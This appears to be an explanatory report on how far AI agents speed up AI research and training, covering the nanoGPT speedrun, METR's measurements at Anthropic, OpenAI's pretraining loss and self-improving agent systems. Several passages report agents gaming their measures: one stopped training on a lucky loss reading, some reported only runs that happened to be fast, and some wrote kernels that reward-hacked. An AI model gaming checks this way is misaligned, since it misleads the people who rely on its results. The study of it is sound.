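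Anthropic warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. To make a program 52 times as fast, an agent has to remove 98% of its running time. A production run has much less that can be removed. For example, better use of the chips could have made the training of Reflection AI's Beam only about four times as fast. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the test runs on ordinary processors, so it also leaves out GPU kernels and the communication among thousands of chips.

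The comparison between models is more useful, since they all start from the same code. It shows that newer models are much better at this kind of work, but faster training may not be the reason, because Anthropic also changed the data, the methods and the amount of computing that year.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people had already optimized its code for two years. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text that it has not trained on. Contestants start from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million weights and can change almost anything except the data. Whoever sets a record publishes the code, and the next contestant builds on it.

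In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records, set by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR sorted the records by the source of their main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and newly invented techniques another 1.6 times. So most of the speedup came from bringing an old program up to date. Inventions became more common later, but the most influential one, the optimizer Muon, came early, and developers of much larger models then adopted it.

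Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person:

- Hiverge improved how the GPUs share the work, and adjusted the connections that let data skip layers.
- Locus wrote a fused kernel for computing the loss.
- Aster improved how a kernel reads and writes memory.
- Station raised the lowest value in the learning-rate schedule and had the model train on short pieces of text first.

Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but they were similar to those in other recent records set by people. The teams did not disclose how much computing the agents used, and it is unclear how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

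METR gives four reasons for caution about this evidence. The agents' models may have seen the contest's code or related papers in training. The list of records leaves out attempts that failed. Methods that help a model with 124 million weights may not help one with 100 billion. And pretraining is only one part of AI research, so it is unclear how much the rest would speed up if pretraining got faster.

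### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

METR (2026) ran six models on the speedrun itself to find out what agents cost, and published the results in July. Each model started from record 78 (85.56 seconds) and could use 32 H100s. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including GPU time.

The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, because the models had only picked out runs that happened to be fast. The two newest models found real savings, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

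For comparison, METR interviewed two of the contest's most productive contributors and asked a language model to estimate the work behind every record. METR roughly estimates that people need 16 hours for each 1% saved, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, Opus 4.8's improvement would have cost about $3,750 in human labor. The two contributors had also each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper, though it probably wouldn't let the agents find larger savings.

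METR summarizes each model's result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents outperform people on budgets below the horizon, but not above it. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

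Shortening an 86-second run by 1.5% saves about a cent per run, so spending $10,000 to achieve this is worthwhile only if the methods also help larger models, as Muon did.

The table shows some of the changes the two agents made, with the opinion of the contest's maintainer.

| Kind of change | What the agent did | Estimated saving | Maintainer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Opus 4.8 cut the schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and gave the last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
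| Model design | Opus 4.8 shortened some attention windows in the last stage from five blocks of text to three | 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
| Averaging weights | GPT-5.5 used a moving average of the output layer's weights for the final test | 0.5% | Good |
| Data loading | GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that prepares text for the GPUs | 0.4% | Good |
| Optimizer | GPT-5.5 stopped updating some small groups of weights for the last 40 steps or so | 0.1–0.2% | Acceptable, but less general |
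| Stopping point | Opus 4.8 kept training after the schedule ended and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |

Opus 4.8's change to the learning-rate schedule cut the number of training steps by 4%, but the training time fell by less than 1%. The original schedule had three equal stages of about 483 steps, and the model trained on the longest pieces of text in the last one. Opus 4.8 cut the first two stages to about 431 steps each and lengthened the last to about 528, and the model reached the target about 60 steps earlier. The time saving was smaller probably because steps in the last stage take longer. If they take twice as long as the others, the old schedule takes as long as 1,933 short steps and the new one as long as 1,918, a saving of 0.8%.

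The rejected change is a mild form of reward hacking. Measured loss fluctuates, so a program that stops the first time the loss reaches 3.28 benefits from a lucky measurement. This saves time in the contest but doesn't help anyone train a better model. The maintainer would accept changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's saving and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving savings of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

METR also tested whether the agents were just remembering the answers. In earlier runs that started from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the speedrun, then used methods from later records. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78, so the agents probably discovered the savings in the table themselves.

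The data also bear on whether ideas get harder to find, which the exponent β measures in the growth model from the 2025 dispute. METR found that people needed about the same amount of work for each 1% cut in training time as it fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This would put β close to zero in the contest, which favors acceleration, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak because it comes from people's memories and a language model's estimates, which were 37% below the contributors' own.

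### Newer models find more, but few new ideas

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test on another track of the contest, where contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. The program that needs the fewest training steps wins. In May the AI company let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work on it for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code's best program needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Claude Code could look up people's latest records during the experiment and build on them.

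For a larger test in August, Prime Intellect removed internet access and ran 18 models, most of them several times. All started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result, which the contest had not yet confirmed, was 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to complete eight training runs whose average loss beat the target by a small margin, so that luck was unlikely to explain the result.

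After 24 hours, the best runs of three Anthropic models had reached these results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at this point, so Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could be chance. Prime Intellect let Fable 5 continue for almost nine days, and it reached 2,726 steps. That is 17% below the starting point and 82% of the way to the human result. About half of that improvement came on the first day.

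A loop can compound only if better models find larger savings, and this test suggests that they do. But the savings did not help make these models better.

Most models proposed similar ideas, and the best ones differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one unlucky run. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful method because of bugs in its code. The strongest models repeated tests when the result was close, and returned to old ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together.

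None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about Prime Intellect's experiments, Bakouch (2026) reports having expected the earlier agents to invent new optimizers, but they mostly combined ideas from existing papers. Language models can write any function, unlike the search that found Lion, but in these tests they stayed close to known methods.

This track also counts only steps, so the results don't show how much training time the agents would save.

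### Autoresearch and Recursive

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a simpler system called autoresearch and tested it on nanochat, his small language model project. Its agent edits the training program, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss on unseen text falls. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20.

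Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. The time it needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). That is an 11% reduction, or about 0.6% per change on average. The result is good evidence that the changes work beyond the model the agent tuned, but the larger model was tiny compared with commercial ones.

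Some of the changes fixed oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and a set of weights that lacked regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small). Karpathy had tuned the program by hand and thought it was already in good shape.

Garry's List shows the changes from a different autoresearch run, which kept 15 of 83 experiments. The agent lengthened the learning-rate decay, changed several learning rates, added a layer and shortened some attention windows. It also halved the batch, the amount of text per step, to fit more steps into five minutes. Whether this last change helps depends on the test. A smaller batch makes the gradients noisier and gives a large cluster less work to divide among its chips, a drawback that an agent with only one GPU and five minutes can't discover.

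*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which Recursive (2026) published in June, reports results on both nanochat and the speedrun. Recursive is a startup that wants to build self-improving AI. Its system runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks the results for reward hacking.

Recursive compared its system's nanochat program with the best one from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of agents had worked on the same task. The system's program reached a loss of 0.9109 in five minutes, compared with 0.9372 for the public project's. It also needed about 23% less training time to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight run. The gains came from many parts of the program, including the model's design, the optimizer, the attention layers and the compiler settings. When the system started from an unoptimized program instead, it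 reached 0.9344, still slightly better than the public project's result. Recursive notes that the underlying language models may already have learned many of the techniques.

The system lowered the speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a 2.8% reduction. METR estimates that an improvement of that size would take people about $7,000 worth of work. The community had already made training more than 30 times faster, and some of its records had involved agents too. An executive quoted by Amazon, which supplies Recursive with computing power, said Recursive's results had "outpaced years of community-driven optimization", which is misleading for the speedrun.

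In all these experiments, agents improved the training of small models that cannot do research themselves. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk with the same title as Recursive's report, the company's Richard Socher (2026) similarly distinguishes short optimization runs such as autoresearch from research systems that improve themselves.

### doubleAI: Changing a network while it trains

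doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an attempt, published in November, to let an agent change a network in the middle of training. Autoresearch edits a program and starts again. doubleAI's agent looks inside the partly trained network, works out what it is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the network itself. Training then continues.

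The agent's most unusual changes are "code layers", short programs that it writes and inserts into the network. Ordinary training then adjusts the other weights, including those that control how much the network relies on each program.

doubleAI tested this on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classic algorithms such as sorting. An ordinary network learned to solve problems of the sizes it had trained on but often failed on sizes in between. A network might, for example, sort lists of 8 and 12 numbers correctly and fail on lists of 10. Training it for twice as long did not solve the problem. With code layers, accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%.

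This task suits the method because a short program that sorts 8 numbers can sort 10 just as well. Most of what a language model learns from text doesn't follow exact rules, and doubleAI acknowledges that an agent can't write it as code. The result is a gain in accuracy and doesn't show how much computing the method would save in training a large language model.

In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself, using code that reads the numbers passed between its layers. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% without the modification to 71% with it. Because the model improved its own accuracy, this is closer to literal self-improvement than AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, which only sped up the training of later Gemini models. But the two competitions have only a few dozen problems between them,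 so the gain amounts to a handful of extra correct answers.

Solving more competition problems doesn't necessarily make the model better at designing code layers. Testing that would require directly comparing how well the original and modified models design them.

### AIDE²: One agent rewrites another

Researchers at the startup Weco ran a comparison of this kind. Their system, AIDE², improves an AI research agent by rewriting its code, meaning the software that decides what the underlying language model sees and which ideas the agent pursues. Weco announced it in July, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave a full account in September. It has two loops:

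1. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model to predict something accurately. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, which covers both the language model and the experiments.
2. The system scores the finished programs on private data that the agent cannot see. The average over all tasks is the agent's grade.
3. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best version so far. The system grades the new version, and if it beats the old one, it becomes the version to improve next.

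The fixed budget prevents an agent from raising its grade by spending more. The private data make it harder for the agent to succeed by exploiting the scores it can see.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Because the system keeps the highest of many noisy grades, part of the increase could be luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them.

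The final agent differs from the original in two main ways. The original always built on its best program so far. The new one switches between five approaches, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different approach on its best program. It also no longer includes its whole history in every prompt. This made typical prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on the other three, so the same budget allows more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused the improvement, but they found that one of them, a rule meant to avoid programs with lucky scores, never affected a choice.

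They also tested the agents on kernels. Each agent wrote kernels that ran fast in isolation, which the researchers then inserted into the training programs of three small networks to see how much of the speedup remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the human-built agent. The final agent improved substantially on the original but had only three fewer cases of reward hacking than the human-built agent.

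During the eight-day run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agent it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. The gains accumulated but could not compound, because the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for compounding in a separate experiment called the ignition test. They had the best version from the first half of the run rewrite itself for 50 steps and, for comparison, had the human-built agent rewrite the same version for 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because they ran each setup only three times. The test went better than Google's attempt to use the learned optimizer VeLO to train a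 copy of itself, which diverged.

Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE² on the company's scale for self-improving systems. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) explains the scale in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. At level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human development. At level 2, the improved agent is also better at making improvements, and at level 3, progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

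The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions, provides better evidence for level 2. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The score reached only 39% when a single, unchanging agent made all the changes. The improved versions therefore seem to have been better at making further improvements, which is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task. Neither this system nor AIDE² changed the language model inside the agent, so their gains did not make any language model cheaper to train.

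## 2026: Measured acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 agents made small training programs much faster, and Claude Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's test program 52-fold. If AI systems do similar work on the models that companies sell, those models should be improving faster than before. Data published in November 2026 help test this. METR published an assessment of Anthropic after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5.

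### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

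METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies that the older trend was about 15 points a year.

The 95% interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

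Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that its scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then rose at the old rate. The public models alone would leave room for that argument. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A jump could still be part of the explanation. When dprkay refitted the data with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one.

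When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the team agreed. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and gradable answers, and it rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic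 progress estimates and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. These would be the most useful data for working out where the acceleration came from.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic's figures mostly describe how much work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's models rated who had led it. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

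Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times the code would mean for research. Kwa stresses that colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions. The simplest version of the calculation treats code and all other research work as two ingredients. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output grows by a factor M while everything else stays the same, their total output grows by a factor

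U = M^β

With β at one half, eight times the code gives √8 (about 2.83) times the research output per person. The calculation assumes no speedup in the other half of the job, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, and this limits the total gain.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between code and other work. The lower σ is, the less researchers can replace other work with code, and the less extra code helps unless other work increases too. Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on σ when M is 8. If σ is low, researchers must have shifted time from coding to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive to yield the extra code. The additional time for other work nearly offsets the lower value of the extra code.

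The cancellation works only near M = 8. In October Anthropic gave a much larger figure in a securities filing. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae. The baselines differ, and the definitions may too, so the two figures don't necessarily mean that output grew more than fivefold in one quarter. The table applies Kwa's equations to both figures.

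| σ | Research output per person, from 8 times the code | From 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

At 45 times, the result depends almost entirely on a number nobody has measured. In the first row, AI would also have to make each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. Counting lines of code has become a poor way to estimate research output, even though the counts are higher than ever.

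Some of the new code is also worth less than the old. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for a given task is now 1.83 times as long, roughly the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. Kwa also adjusted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and with both adjustments estimated that research output rose to between 1.84 and 2.08 times its earlier level. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. The calculation could also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. A speedup of 1.3 in the rest of the work would raise the original estimate of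 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

Even that is not the speed of AI progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a labor speedup of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires a labor speedup of 3.52. Research could therefore be less than twice as fast with an eightfold increase in code, even before allowing for wordy or useless code.

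OpenAI's internal figures have the same limitation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* covers measurements that OpenAI published on September 6. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per active experimenter, a measure closer to research output than hours or spending, reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

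### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks other factors were important in late 2025, when the trend changed, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on the question.

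In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR gave these answers little weight. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure of this size is nevertheless about what a doubling of progress would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

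1. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to do more than double its pace for the total to double. For example, if each used to contribute half of the growth, software must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
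2. Better software comes from researchers and experiments together. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speedup has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an even larger speedup to keep the new pace. Cotra suggests about 10 times.

Cotra's 10 and Kwa's 3.52 both describe the labor speedup needed for a doubling. They differ mostly because Kwa means a doubling in the pace of research, while Cotra means a doubling in how fast the models' abilities grow, and part of that growth comes from bigger training runs. Either figure could be right, but Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from the code data is below both. Either AI helps a great deal with work other than coding, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

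One candidate is compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the scale of training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly how. If labor and experiment compute both double, research also doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labor supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If the same split applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, labor's share is 55% of that, or 44% of the total. One could still credit AI with the extra compute, because AI gave the company the reason to buy it. The distinction matters mainly for predicting what would happen if Anthropic could not get more chips.

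The acceleration could also have happened without AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the companies' scores on the public version of the index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's scores changed in a similar way about a year later, perhaps because it got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This would also explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes all developers, since the industry's leading scores had already sped up in 2024. The explanation fits less well with METR and others' observation that AI now does a great deal of Anthropic's daily work,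 unless that work adds little to the final models.

It is harder still to tell whether the speedup compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now considers the first link much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in scores came with a large rise in AI's contribution. On the second, he argues that labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute shortage, and that this rules out the most pessimistic versions of the bottleneck argument from the 2025 dispute. Tadepalli's point weakens this inference, because if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute along with its labor, we can't tell from its record what labor would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

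### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public statements in 2026 lagged behind some of its internal estimates. In April it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a model) that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's progress. In its August risk report it acknowledged that progress had sped up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

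METR also read the private version of the August report. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was therefore literally consistent with the private estimate, but METR argued that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

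This was METR's second criticism of the kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its employees with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

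### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks like those in AECI become less informative as models approach perfect scores. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies also compare pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's losses for 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but have not gone through reinforcement learning. The company had measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

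OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes as another step below GPT-6.2.

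The factor of seven is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore means a much smaller acceleration in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. In a note of December 5, METR hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing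 more tokens.

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens can raise a model's loss per token without the model being any worse, so the early part of the trend may be too flat if OpenAI did not correct for this. But the change came well before 2026 and can't explain the steep part.

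The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. The curve bends at about that time. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it could have used earlier. This would produce a steep drop for a while, then a return to a slower rate. An acceleration caused by AI should continue or grow as the models improve, but a few months of data can't distinguish the two.

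### Data that would separate the explanations

More compute, better algorithms and better training data can each improve a model, and AI can help with all three. Agents might write kernels that get more out of the same chips, find a better optimizer or filter the training data. To measure AI's share of an improvement, one would first have to divide the improvement among these three sources, then estimate what people would have achieved in each without AI.

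| Possible cause | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | METR rules out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic; gw thinks OpenAI had unused compute | Compute for each pretraining run, and separately for experiments |
| Better algorithms | Anthropic redacted METR's estimates | Loss of the old and new training programs with the same data and compute |
| Better data | No published figures | Loss of one training program on the old and new data, with the same compute |
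| Reasoning training | nostalgebraist finds one doubling of the trend at each company, about a year apart | Scores before and after reinforcement learning for models with the same pretraining |
| AI assistance | METR's guess of 80% at Anthropic | Records of which changes agents found, and similar projects with and without agents |

If a company adds more code to its training mix, its models' loss on code will fall, but they may not improve at anything else. To check for this, OpenAI's record also needs the same 13 models' loss on several other kinds of unseen text.

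The companies already have most of this information. They know how much compute each run used, and developers routinely train small models to compare old and new methods. The last row of the table is the exception because it requires an experiment. A company could give randomly chosen teams a weaker agent for a few months and compare their results with other teams' results, but this would slow the chosen teams down.

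### The missing share for kernels and schedules

None of these figures shows how much of the acceleration comes from kernels, compilers, job placement or learning-rate schedules. Bot Mutiny notes that METR published no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages of training. OpenAI's record gives one loss per model, which combines the effects of every change since the previous model. Google DeepMind's 1% figure for Gemini is still a more precise measurement of an AI system speeding up its own training than anything in the two newer datasets.

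Earlier figures give a rough upper limit on what faster code could have contributed. Suppose a company doubled its chip utilization and used the saving to train its next model on twice the compute. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that the model would score about 4.5 points higher on the capabilities index. If Anthropic's version of the index uses a similar scale, its scores are now rising about 14 points a year faster than before. Even such a large improvement in utilization would therefore explain only about a third of the acceleration, and only for one year. Adding 14 points would take over 200 savings of 1%.

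The loss data support the same conclusion. In DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.024, while OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. The formula describes loss on general text rather than on OpenAI's code, so the comparison shows only the order of magnitude.

Both calculations leave out indirect benefits, such as extra experiments on the same chips. The hardware ceiling on kernel gains also doesn't apply to better optimizers and learning-rate schedules. But if a company's models improve twice as fast for several years, kernels alone can't account for much of that.

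### The companies' responses

Pachocki expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building its successors. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, partly to work on alignment and monitoring.

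OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to slow AI development by restricting a single model. In August, it moved its Astra models into more secure environments because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to these models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Research on those GPUs could still speed up the development of later models.

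Pachocki's loss measurements were meant to support a different kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica summarizes two of Kaplan's concerns: companies could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

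Anthropic has taken three steps that directly affect AI-assisted model development. Claude Fable 5, released in June, limits how much it helps users develop frontier models. This can slow outside developers, but Anthropic's researchers can use internal models.

The second step was to declare that the company had reached a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Cotra, the July 2026 policy requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. On November 10 Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than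 what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate alone doesn't settle whether the observed progress would have been enough, because METR compared Anthropic with a rather slow period in the company's history and the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest.

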